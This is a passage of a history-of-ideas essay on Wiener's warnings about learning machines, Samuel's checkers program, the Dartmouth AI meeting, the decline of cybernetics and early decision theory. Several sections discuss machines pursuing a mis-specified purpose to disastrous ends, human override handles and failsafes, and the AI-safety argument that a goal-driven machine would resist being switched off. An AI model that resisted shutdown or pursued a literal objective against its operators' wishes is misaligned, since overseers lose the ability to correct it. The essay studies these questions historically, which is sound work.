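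In Wiener's account, the machine stops playing from time to time and works out which weights would best have separated the games it won from those it lost, whereas Samuel's program could learn in the middle of a game, using its own look-ahead as the standard. In both versions, the machine uses the results of play to correct its policy.

Wiener wrote in *Science* that the program could beat the person who had programmed it after 10 to 20 playing hours, while Samuel had reported 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. In 1964 Wiener gave the time as "a day or so". His figures are too high if they refer to the same experiment, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Samuel gave the program the rules, a preference for quick wins and slow defeats, and an incomplete list of features that might matter. More importantly, he did not tell it how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good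 or bad.

Wiener made the result sound broader than it was. He admitted that Samuel was no checkers expert and could beat his program again after some instruction and practice. Good amateurs called the weight-adjusting version "tricky but beatable". In 1962 the program won a single game against Robert Nealey. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, retellings exaggerated the win until people wrongly thought checkers had been solved.

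Samuel's program is therefore good evidence that a machine can form a strategy its maker did not foresee. But it does not support Wiener's further claim that such machines escape their makers' completely effective control. Although the program could beat Samuel at checkers, he could turn the computer off whenever he liked, and winning at checkers was the purpose he wanted it to have.

### Literal wishes and clever slaves

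Wiener had to take his examples of machines given the wrong purpose from war planning and folklore. He thought it likely that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine couldn't learn from many real wars, as a checkers program learns from many games, because humanity would probably be gone before it had enough examples. It would have to learn from war games, in which someone has defined victory. Wiener warned that if that definition differs from what the country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything else, including the nation's survival.

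In Goethe's poem, the sorcerer's apprentice uses his master's magic to make a broom carry water. His request is reasonable, but he has forgotten the words that stop the broom, and he nearly drowns before his master returns. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 on a magic talisman. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son, and offers £200 in consolation. The man got what he asked for, but he had not thought to add that he didn't want the money at the cost of his son's life, and nobody could list every such condition in advance.

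Wiener also compared the use of intelligent machines to slavery. A slaveholder wants a slave who is intelligent enough to be useful and who obeys completely, but Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He imagined clever Greek slaves controlling their duller Roman masters. He thought machines would come closer to dominating people as they became more capable.

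His only support for this was the example of the Greek slave, which is weak. The slave had desires of his own before anyone bought him, but a machine that gets better at checkers doesn't acquire a wish to do something else. Following instructions can still conflict with using judgment. A servant who always carries out the exact words will sometimes produce a result his master didn't want, as in "The Monkey's Paw", and one who acts on what his master should have said is relying on his own opinion of what that is. The danger of a servant using his own judgment is nearly the opposite of the danger in the fables, where the magic has no judgment at all. Wiener conflated the two, which made it easy for critics to think he was warning about machines that rebel.

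### Handles, failsafes and human critics

In the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), Wiener gave the mathematics of machines that copy other machines, using the "white boxes" he had designed to imitate an unknown device. He explained this again without the mathematics in *God and Golem, Inc.* The copying is never exact, and each copy can be the original for the next, so small errors can persist and accumulate as variations do in living things. Wiener presented this as a comparison with biology and did not count it among the dangers, though it is another way a machine can end up with behaviour that no designer planned.

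*God and Golem, Inc.* also explains more clearly when the danger arises. A machine can learn any task with a clear, objective test of success. Checkers has such a test, because a player always knows whether he has won even if he doesn't know how to win, but the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland* does not, because the Queen keeps changing the rules. Wiener expected people to apply learning machines to war and business, which resemble games but lack an agreed test, and to be tempted to make one up.

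People usually get what they want in stages, comparing each intermediate result with what they expected, and they can turn back if they dislike where they are going. Wiener wrote that in this process "the feedback goes through us". If engineers build the whole loop into a machine that nobody can inspect until the end, they have to foresee every step. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle for taking over. This fills part of the gap in the 1960 article, because a machine with an imperfect purpose is safer if people can check its progress and take control.

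He was less hopeful about failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a broken pump empties itself instead of exploding. He thought they were useful against dangers that engineers already understood, but of very little value against dangers that nobody had recognised. He believed that people had survived their own badly chosen aims partly because they lacked the power to carry them out fully, and that better machines would remove that protection.

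Wiener's most practical proposal concerned machine translation. Nobody could write complete rules for what makes a translation good. One partial test was to translate a text from English into Danish and have an independent machine translate it back. A person who knew English could then judge whether the result was equivalent to the original. Wiener suggested that an expert translator train the machine by correcting it as a schoolteacher corrects pupils. The machine could also offer several versions of each sentence and let the expert choose. He wanted a similar arrangement in medicine, with the machine picking out evidence and the doctor completing the diagnosis.

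When a human critic judges the results instead of a formula, nobody has to write the purpose down in full. The method works only if the critic can recognise a good result and has time to examine it. Wiener saw that it would fail for nuclear war, because no one had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so there were no experts to act as critics.

He also thought that people sometimes want a machine to decide for them. He called the engineers and managers most prone to this "gadget worshipers", and suspected that they wanted to escape responsibility for a terrible decision. People had long done the same by other means, such as drawing lots among shipwrecked sailors to choose who will be eaten, or giving blank cartridges to some members of a firing squad.

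### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, whose own program was the basis for much of Wiener's case, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what someone has put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

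Samuel's checkers program strongly supports this argument. He did not choose the final weights, but he wrote the rule that adjusted them, and every change followed from that rule and the positions the program met. Another program could adjust the rule, but somebody would have to write instructions for that too. However many levels engineers add, the chain leads back to a person. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks a new purpose enters along the way must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine. In his view, if the factory makes too many bottles, whoever told it to do so is to blame.

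Much of this is compatible with Wiener's warning. The machinery can ruin the factory owner without having a will, by giving him the maximum production he asked for. A war machine that sacrificed its own country for points would be acting on one of Samuel's subsidiary intentions, since it would have derived the sacrifice from the definition of victory it was given. A programmer can know that the result will follow from the instructions without knowing in advance what it will be.

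Wiener had invited the attack, though, by explicitly rejecting the saying that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody puts it in, and by writing of machines dominating people. Samuel was right that a checkers program that adjusts weights supports neither claim.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed mainly about whether human understanding keeps up with the machines people build. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's view at length. Samuel thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine will display. People could therefore build more powerful machines only by understanding more, and their control would grow with their understanding. Wiener thought people might not understand a machine until after it had acted.

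Samuel's program is weak support for his side. He understood the learning procedure completely but did not know the right weights, and the program still learned to beat him. So a person can know exactly how a machine learns without knowing what it will do once it has learned. Samuel explained his defeats by saying that the machine could do in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He meant that the program was not really cleverer than he was, but that difference in speed was what worried Wiener.

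Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He returned to the dispute in comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani about one of Wiener's earlier papers (Samuel, 1981). In one draft he described Wiener's later attitude to automation as an "almost paranoid obsession" and said it was ironic that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified". In another he wrote that people who shared Wiener's view did science and civilisation a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings.

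In the drafts, Samuel also endorsed a conclusion from Wiener's earlier paper, which Samuel dated to 1952. Wiener had written that the danger of machines was not that they might have a will of their own, but that they would embody human stupidity and shortcomings. Samuel called this "still valid", and Wiener said something similar about the war game in 1960. Samuel also noted that Wiener had been calm earlier because computers were far inferior to the brain in size and complexity. Newer chips were narrowing that gap, and Samuel feared they would only have made Wiener more anxious.

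Wiener's warning was a poor forecast of the two decades after 1960, and Samuel could fairly point to the good that computers had done. But in the same comments he said that computers had mostly stored and processed information, and that the automatic factory had still not fully arrived. Wiener's argument was about learning systems that people could not correct in time. The machines Samuel described were not like that, so their good record is weak evidence about what such systems would do.

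### Who took notice

The press listened at once. According to the online quotation collection *Norbert Wiener*, *Time* reported the Chicago lecture on 11 January 1960 under the headline "Revolt of the Machines", in slightly different wording from the *Science* text. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces other newspaper stories from the period, including one in which IBM experts assured readers that electronic brains would not take over the world. It also describes an essay that Wiener wrote for *The New York Times* in 1949, which the newspaper did not print at the time. In that essay he already used the monkey's paw and the genie in the bottle to explain that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to have asked. This half of his argument is therefore a decade older than Samuel's paper. Samuel's program gave him an example of the other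 half, that a machine's strategy can surprise its maker.

U.S. News & World Report interviewed Wiener in February 1964, a few weeks before he died, and published the interview as *Machines Smarter Than Men?*. When asked whether computers might get the upper hand over people, he said there was definitely such a danger and that it came from intellectual laziness. If people let machines become smarter than themselves, he said, the result would be suicide and not assassination. He repeated his warning about war games and said that computers should not decide when to launch nuclear weapons but should show what would happen, under many different circumstances, if someone did. He was less careful elsewhere in the interview. He claimed that people used computers intelligently in only 10 per cent of cases, and when asked whether they sometimes used automation unintelligently, he said they definitely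 did but that examples were not his field.

Burck's article came out that October. He opens with the sorcerer's apprentice and asks whether people will hand important decisions over to computers, but he never mentions Wiener. He does discuss a warning in *Science* by David L. Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur L. Kobler that military computers might react too fast for the people nominally in charge to make any judgment. Burck thought they had a valid point but a one-sided case, based on supposition instead of experience. He wrote that experts were already studying the problem of speed, and that a company that left its decisions to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. Competition might well discipline a bottle factory, because it can go bankrupt and others will take its place, but it offers much less protection against a mistake in nuclear war, because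 there would be no chance to try again.

Philosophers of computing later valued Wiener's work for more than its warning about machines given the wrong purpose. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum credits him with seeing during the Second World War that feedback science and digital computers together would have enormous social and ethical effects, and with starting to write and lecture about those effects soon after the war ended.

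People who worried specifically about advanced AI seem to have come to the 1960 article late. A contributor to an online forum where they gathered posted long extracts from it and was struck by how much it overlapped with the forum's own discussions, which suggests that the forum had not learned the argument from Wiener. The post compared Wiener's words with two pieces that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk at length, had already written. One was an essay on why it is so hard to state a wish safely, and the other was a proposal for designing the goals of a benevolent AI.

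Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, quoted the article's sentence about the machine's purpose in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and titled an essay published the same year "The Purpose Put into the Machine". He used the sentence to argue against building machines that pursue a fixed objective, and many people in AI safety now know it through him.

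Freethink says that Wiener's concerns "no doubt influenced" the people who raise similar ones today, but gives no evidence of who read him and when. The stories they share, such as the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, prove little because they are widely known. Wiener's 1960 article also lacks an important concern of many AI safety researchers, that a machine pursuing a goal would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not reach the goal if they did. The machines he describes don't resist their operators, who find out too late that they should have intervened. It is more likely that AI safety researchers found the problem of the wrong purpose independently, and that Russell and others then recognised that Wiener had stated it first.

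## Why did artificial intelligence turn from feedback to logic?

Early researchers in artificial intelligence mostly wrote programs that reasoned with symbols, and made little use of Wiener's theory of feedback. But logic had also been part of cybernetics since 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts published their model of the nerve cell.

### The McCulloch–Pitts neuron

A McCulloch–Pitts neuron is a highly simplified model of a nerve cell. At each time step, it either fires (1) or stays silent (0). It adds up the signals from other cells and fires if the total reaches a fixed threshold. With two inputs, a threshold of 1 makes the neuron compute OR, and a threshold of 2 makes it compute AND.

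| First input | Second input | Total | Output, threshold 1 (OR) | Output, threshold 2 (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

McCulloch and Pitts also allowed inhibitory inputs, any one of which stops the cell from firing. These inputs make it possible to compute NOT, and a network with AND, OR and NOT can compute any statement of elementary logic. For example, to compute "one or the other but not both", an OR cell excites a final cell while an AND cell inhibits it.

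The cells can form loops too. If a cell with a threshold of 1 sends its output back to one of its own inputs, a single signal will make it fire at every later tick. The loop therefore stores a record that the signal came, whereas the loops that interested Wiener corrected errors.

Von Neumann borrowed these idealised neurons in 1945 to describe the design of a digital computer. According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, people in the circle that soon took the name "cybernetics" regarded the modern computer as a thinking machine.

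### The Dartmouth meeting

In August 1955, four men proposed a two-month, ten-person summer research project on what they called "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester had helped design an IBM computer, and Claude Shannon worked at Bell Labs. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every aspect of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to imitate it.

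The 1955 Dartmouth proposal for research on artificial intelligence listed seven topics, none of which was feedback: programming computers, using language, networks of artificial neurons, measuring how much calculation a problem needs, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thinking. According to the proposal, the main obstacle was that nobody could yet write programs that made full use of the computers available.

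The proposal still had ties to cybernetics. It listed Pitts and McCulloch among those who had already done considerable work on neural networks. Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on nerve nets and built a machine that simulated their learning, and Rochester had simulated them on computers. In March 1955, according to History of Information's *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain*, Rochester and McCulloch had sat on the same four-man panel at an engineers' convention in New York. Shannon and McCarthy were editing *Automata Studies*, a book on the theory of abstract machines that included papers by Ashby and von Neumann. The historian Ronald Kline, who worked from unpublished archives, describes the relationships between cybernetics, automata studies and AI in the 1950s as complex.

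The meeting achieved little. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, half of what the organisers wanted, and that the money came after most people had made plans for the summer. Some invitees never came, and nearly all the others stayed only briefly. They did no real joint work and wrote no report. The only results from working programs came from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, whose program proved theorems, and from Samuel, whose program played checkers. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, agrees that the meeting did not produce the advances its organisers had hoped for, but credits it with distinguishing the new field from related ones and defining its main areas.

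McCarthy gave two explanations for the name "artificial intelligence". In 1987 he recalled that Shannon had wanted a modest title for *Automata Studies* and that many of the papers they received seemed pedestrian, so he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" when he named the summer project. He did not mention Wiener in that account. But in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays edited by Brian Bloomfield, he wrote that one of his reasons had been to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him.

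The two explanations are compatible, since he called escaping cybernetics only one of his reasons. But he wrote the review about thirty years after the meeting, when the two fields had long been separate, and people often remember an early choice as more deliberate than it was. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the name a marketing term, meant to tie diverse problems together, appeal to a funder and distance the proposers from Wiener. The seven topics were diverse, but the name was risky as marketing, because Shannon had kept any phrase suggesting machine intelligence out of the title of *Automata Studies* for fear of seeming arrogant.

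### What the symbolic programs did

Newell, Simon and Shaw's program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in elementary logic. Looking for a proof by trying every possible sequence of steps soon becomes impractical. With ten possible steps at each point, there are 100 million sequences of eight steps. A rule of thumb that picks out the two most promising steps each time reduces them to 256. Newell and Simon called such rules heuristics. A heuristic does not guarantee a proof, because it may exclude the right step.

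The Logic Theorist worked mainly backwards from the theorem it had to prove. If the theorem was B, it might search for a known result of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A. It soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was more elegant than theirs.

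The three men then wrote the General Problem Solver, which kept its problem-solving method separate from the facts about any particular subject. It compared the present state with the desired one, identified a difference between them, and looked in a table for an operation that reduces that kind of difference. It applied the operation and compared again. Suppose the program must turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R":

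| Present expression | Difference from the goal | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap the sides of "and" |
| (if not P, then Q) and R | "If … then" where the goal has "or" | Replace "if not P, then Q" with "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the sides of "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | Stop |

This does look like feedback over symbols. The General Problem Solver chooses each operation by checking the result of the last one, and the feedback is negative because each operation is meant to reduce a difference. The program would also pass the test that separates a homing torpedo from a falling brick. If somebody altered the expression halfway through, the next comparison would find the new difference, and the program would work on that.

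A thermostat's error is a number, so the device can respond in proportion to it. The program instead has to work with differences that have no size, such as the difference between "if … then" and "or". It can act on them only because a programmer has supplied a table that matches differences to operations.

The General Problem Solver could also set subgoals when it could not use an operation immediately. Suppose a person wants to paint a ceiling but the ladder is in the shed. Walking to the shed takes the painter further from the ceiling, so a controller that only reduced that distance would never go. The General Problem Solver could make fetching the ladder a subgoal and then return to the ceiling. The 1943 theory of purpose lacked this account of how a system finds a route when it cannot move directly towards its goal.

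The program's loop, however, ran entirely inside the computer. It changed expressions in memory, where every operation had exactly the result the rules specified, without the friction, delay or noise that Wiener's mathematics was meant to handle. A robot that worked out a whole plan this way and then carried it out without sensing the results would be under open-loop control. Pickering similarly contrasts the "cognitive brain" of symbolic AI with the cybernetic picture of a brain connected to the world through feedback loops. The resemblance is real, but it does not show that Newell and Simon got the idea from Wiener.

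According to SysCoI's *Rebraiding cybernetics and AI* (2026), Jill Fain Lehman said at a 2026 symposium on rejoining the two fields that cybernetics treated humans as one instance of self-organising systems, whereas AI treated them as the system that mattered. Her description of AI fits Newell and Simon, who wanted to explain human thought as well as imitate it, but not McCarthy, who wrote in his review that the Dartmouth proposers considered human behaviour only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks.

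### Why cybernetics declined

Cybernetics was still popular when AI got its name. *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, a review of Kline's book *The Cybernetics Moment*, puts the "cybernetics craze" in the 1950s and the decline in the 1960s. There are four common explanations for the decline: AI was more promising technically, digital computers suited AI better, the people involved disliked one another, and the military funded AI.

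The early programs support the technical explanation well. The Logic Theorist proved real theorems within a year or two of its design, while Ashby's homeostat could only return to stability. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early collection of AI papers, argued that it was hard enough to make a machine perform intelligently without starting from the single cell, as "neural cybernetics" required. In the Open University's *Conclusion*, a former AI researcher recalls that people in the field in the mid-1980s dismissed cybernetics as empty theory, an attitude the researcher now considers arrogant and wrong. The researcher adds that cybernetics aimed more at understanding than at building useful machines.

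Systems that learned from feedback also had early success. Samuel's program, the other working system reported at Dartmouth, improved by using an error signal to adjust its weights. The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, also learned from its errors. It was in effect a McCulloch–Pitts neuron with adjustable weights on its inputs.

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such devices cannot compute. The simplest case is "one or the other but not both". A single unit must not fire when it gets no input, so its threshold must be above zero. For it to fire on either input alone, each weight must be at least as large as the threshold. But then the two weights together are larger than the threshold, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, and no amount of training can fix this.

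The proof in *Perceptrons* is correct, but it doesn't apply to a network with another layer of cells, as McCulloch and Pitts's own construction shows. In 1969 no effective way to train such a network was widely known. The Open University's writer says the book killed most research into neural computing for fifteen years, but also suggests that the computers of the time may have been too weak for cybernetic systems. Researchers in the 1960s therefore had sensible grounds for preferring symbols, but they could judge only which method worked on the machines they had, and that was a poor guide to which would work in the end.

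Digital computers explain the change in researchers' methods better than the change in their beliefs. McCarthy claimed that the Dartmouth meeting was the first to emphasise publicly that the key to AI was programming computers and not building special machines. He said that Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby and even von Neumann had not thought in those terms. Alan Turing had, in 1950, but when McCarthy later asked a panel of pioneers whether they had read Turing's paper early in their work, none of them had. Programming had a considerable advantage, because Newell could test a new idea by changing a program, whereas Ashby had to build a new machine. But a digital computer can simulate a feedback loop or a neural network as readily as it can prove a theorem, and Rochester and Samuel were both using IBM's computers that way, so nobody had to give up feedback to use digital computers. Wiener was not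 opposed to them either, as his 1940 memorandum shows.

There was certainly personal dislike. McCarthy wanted to avoid Wiener, and Minsky said that neither Wiener nor von Neumann had influenced him, because he disagreed with their ideas. Minsky did acknowledge a debt to McCulloch and Pitts, so he rejected only part of cybernetics. Wiener had already weakened his own side by breaking with McCulloch in 1951. Papert later admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind the research in *Perceptrons*. Hostility may explain why McCarthy wanted a new name and why Minsky and Papert chose to attack perceptrons, but it cannot explain why their theorems were true or why other people found them persuasive.

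Funding probably had more influence on which field grew. McCarthy gave much of the credit to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who served on the Air Force's scientific advisory board around 1960 and argued that the military was building large command-and-control systems without supporting the science behind them. ARPA, the Defense Department's new research agency, offered to set up and fund an office for this work if he would run it, and he included AI in it. McCarthy thought AI would have developed much more slowly if its researchers had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and engineers. Technology and Society, in another review of *The Cybernetics Moment*, also stresses how much grants from private foundations and the National Science Foundation affected whether new disciplines formed.

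Wiener's pacifism cannot account for the whole decline of cybernetics. He had refused military work since 1947, which may have deprived the field of its most famous advocate in Washington, but his followers were free to accept it. Von Foerster's cybernetics laboratory in Illinois depended heavily on Navy and Air Force contracts. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the Central Intelligence Agency created the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964 out of fear of a "cybernetics gap", so the government was evidently still interested eight years after Dartmouth.

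In 2010, Peter Cariani made the stronger claim that advocates of symbolic AI had gained control of national funding by the mid-1960s and "ruthlessly defunded cybernetics research". He said this effectively ended work on self-organising systems, neural networks and adaptive machines. Rodemann and Bailie (2025) quote him in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data*.

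Papert's own words partly support the claim. He said that he was driven to write *Perceptrons* in part by seeing funds and effort wasted on misleading uses of neural networks, and that "Money was at stake". Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* reproduces his fable retelling the story as a version of Snow White. Two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, get on well until Lord DARPA arrives with the largest coffers in the kingdom. The artificial sister grows jealous and sends Minsky and Papert to kill the other.

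This is evidence of a motive, but it does not show that Minsky or Papert controlled anyone else's grant, and their book came out in 1969, several years after the takeover that Cariani describes. McCarthy, who had reason to play down any such campaign, said that ARPA's money was new. If so, AI could have become well funded without anyone taking a grant away from cybernetics. To settle the matter, a historian would need to find out who applied to the agencies in the 1960s, whom the officials consulted and why they refused particular proposals. McCarthy recommended the agencies' old memoranda as a neglected source. Until someone produces such records, it is safer to say that cybernetics was outspent than that it was defunded.

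The four explanations answer somewhat different questions. The early programs gave people a reason to work on symbols, and ARPA's money let a few laboratories train a generation of students to do it. Digital computers helped both sides, and rivalry made it harder for them to share what they learned.

### Did Wiener's agenda win after all?

In his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, the Berkeley computer scientist and statistician Michael Jordan argued that Wiener's intellectual agenda had since come to dominate under McCarthy's terminology. He linked Wiener's agenda to statistics, pattern recognition, information theory and control, and McCarthy's to logic. He made this point while arguing for less hype and a human-centred engineering discipline, as AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) explains, and the psychologist Stephen José Hanson wrote a rebuttal.

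Jordan's best evidence comes from statistics. Engineers train a language model by having it predict the next piece of a text, comparing the prediction with what comes next, and changing the weights to reduce the error. Wiener's proposed learning predictor had the same structure, although it forecast aircraft positions with eleven weights and a language model has billions. But astronomers were minimising squared errors more than a century before Wiener, and Kolmogorov independently found much the same theory of prediction. Jordan's claim is therefore more convincing about which kind of work succeeded than about where that work came from.

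The evidence from control is mixed. Training uses feedback, and so does a program that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Researchers have also revived learning by trial and error. Yet Rodemann and Bailie point out that most of the theory of machine learning is still static. It typically assumes a fixed set of examples from an unchanging source, and deals with how well a model fitted to them will do on new examples from that source. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who founded this theory in the Soviet Union, were students of Alexander Lerner, a leading practitioner of cybernetics. They published an important 1968 paper in the control section of their academy's proceedings after the statistics section turned it down. The theory therefore descends from cybernetics, but it mostly leaves out the feedback loop between a system and its surroundings.

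Logic has not disappeared either. Programs that play chess and Go use learned scores to judge positions, but they also search through possible moves, as Samuel's did. Systems that write software or check mathematical proofs depend on formal languages, in which a single wrong symbol can ruin the result. All these programs run on digital computers, as McCarthy wanted, and researchers use them to pursue aims from the Dartmouth list, especially the use of language. But researchers have largely abandoned the conjecture that they would achieve those aims by describing intelligence precisely. No one has written down the rules by which people understand sentences, and the engineers who train language models do not try to.

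## Did decision theory come from cybernetics or from economics?

Decision theory came mainly from the study of probability, statistics and economics. Its central results date from 1926 to 1954, and several are older than the word "cybernetics". Feedback theory reached economics in the 1950s, largely through Herbert Simon, who used it to plan factory production before he worked on the Logic Theorist.

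### Utility before 1944

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) begins its history with the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662. The textbook advised anyone trying to obtain a good or avoid an evil to consider how likely it is as well as how good or bad it is. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli turned this kind of advice into a calculation. He proposed that people average the usefulness of money instead of the money itself. On his formula, usefulness rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each extra pound adds less the more someone has. Someone whose total wealth is £100 would then be indifferent between keeping it and taking a bet with an even chance of ending up with £200 or £50, although the average result of the bet is £125.

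Bernoulli assumed that people had such a scale. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, explained how to measure it in an essay written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death. He started with an event that a person does not care about in itself, such as how a coin lands. If she wants one prize more than another but doesn't mind which of them goes with heads, she treats heads as having a probability of one half. If she is then indifferent between prize B for certain and an even chance of A or C, the utility of B lies halfway between those of A and C. Repeating this step gives a finer and finer scale, which Ramsey could then use to work out from her other bets how likely she thinks any event is.

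Ramsey was the first to derive both utilities and probabilities from choices, though few people noticed at the time. Lambert and colleagues call his work the first quantitative application of the older ideas, but Bernoulli had a formula nearly two centuries earlier.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed numerical payoffs for their theory of games. A poker player who sometimes bluffs is choosing between mixtures of results, so the payoffs must be numbers that can sensibly be averaged. In their 1944 book, they derived such numbers from preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* points out that the formula was formally the same as Bernoulli's and that their main contribution was to give it axioms. The full proof came in the second edition, which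 is why Columbia University's *Expected-Utility Axioms* gives the date as 1947.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, lists four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some chance of A, with C otherwise, that she likes exactly as much as B for certain.
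- Independence: if she likes one lottery at least as much as another, she still does when somebody mixes the same third lottery into both in the same proportion.

The theorem is that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms has a utility function *u*, and she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. EconPort, a teaching site for economics, gives the formula for a lottery with outcomes *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

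*u*(lottery) = *p*₁*u*(*a*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*a*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*a*ₙ)

Conversely, anyone who always maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) confirmed both directions with proof-checking software in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the example of a person deciding whether to live on a boat. Let A be life on a boat that comes through the storms undamaged, B be staying in her home town, and C be life on a boat with storm damage. Suppose she is indifferent between B for certain and a 70 per cent chance of A with a 30 per cent chance of C. If A has a utility of 1 and C of 0, then

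*u*(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

From this one answer we can predict a choice she has not yet made, between a first lottery with an even chance of B or C and a second with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of C. Their expected utilities are 0.35 and 0.40, so she should take the second. By independence, she can replace B in the first lottery with the 70–30 mixture she likes equally well, which gives a 35 per cent chance of A and a 65 per cent chance of C. The second lottery has the same two outcomes but a higher chance of A, the one she prefers. If she still takes the first, either her tastes have changed or she does not satisfy the axioms.

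The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, like the zero point and degree size on a thermometer. If A is 100 and C is 20, B becomes 76 and the two lotteries score 48 and 52, in the same order as before. The 0.7 therefore measures the risk she would accept, and doesn't mean that staying at home would make her seven-tenths as happy as the boat.

The theorem also does not describe how she makes up her mind. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, rational people need only act as if they maximised expected utility, and need not have heard of it. Cybernetics, by contrast, was about how a mechanism reaches its goal. The theorem requires only that choices be consistent with one another, and it applies even to somebody who chooses once and never learns the result. Utility does, however, provide a rule for trading one goal against another, which feedback alone could not give the tenant who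 wanted both a warm room and a low bill.

People do not always satisfy the axioms. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that many people make. They take $1 million for certain over a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. With the utility of nothing set at 0, the first choice requires

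*u*($1m) > 0.10*u*($5m) + 0.89*u*($1m), or 0.11*u*($1m) > 0.10*u*($5m)

and the second requires the opposite, so no utilities fit both. Leonard Savage, the statistician in the Macy group, first chose in this way himself and then decided that he had made a mistake. He could say that because he used the axioms as a standard for correcting choices. Allais thought that the mistake was in the axiom.

### Wald's losses and Savage's probabilities

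Abraham Wald brought decisions into statistics. He was a mathematician who had worked in Vienna at the economic institute Morgenstern directed, and he moved to the United States in 1938. From 1939, he asked what somebody should do after seeing a set of data, whereas statisticians had usually asked what the data show. He judged a procedure by its risk, meaning its average loss.

Suppose a buyer can test one item from a batch before deciding whether to accept it. A tenth of the items are defective in a good batch, and half are defective in a bad one. Rejecting a good batch costs £2,000, and accepting a bad one costs £10,000. The buyer might accept the batch if the item works, or ignore the test.

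| Rule | Risk if the batch is good | Risk if the batch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if the item works | 0.1 × £2,000 = £200 | 0.5 × £10,000 = £5,000 |
| Always accept | £0 | £10,000 |
| Always reject | £2,000 | £0 |

No rule is best in both columns. Wald studied the rule whose worst risk is smallest, which here means always rejecting. He took this idea, called minimax, from von Neumann's theory of games. In effect, it treats nature as an opponent who sends the worst possible batch, so it can be very cautious. If nine batches in ten are good, always rejecting costs £1,800 on average and the test costs £680. But to compare the rules by average cost, the buyer needs to know, or at least believe, that nine in ten are good.

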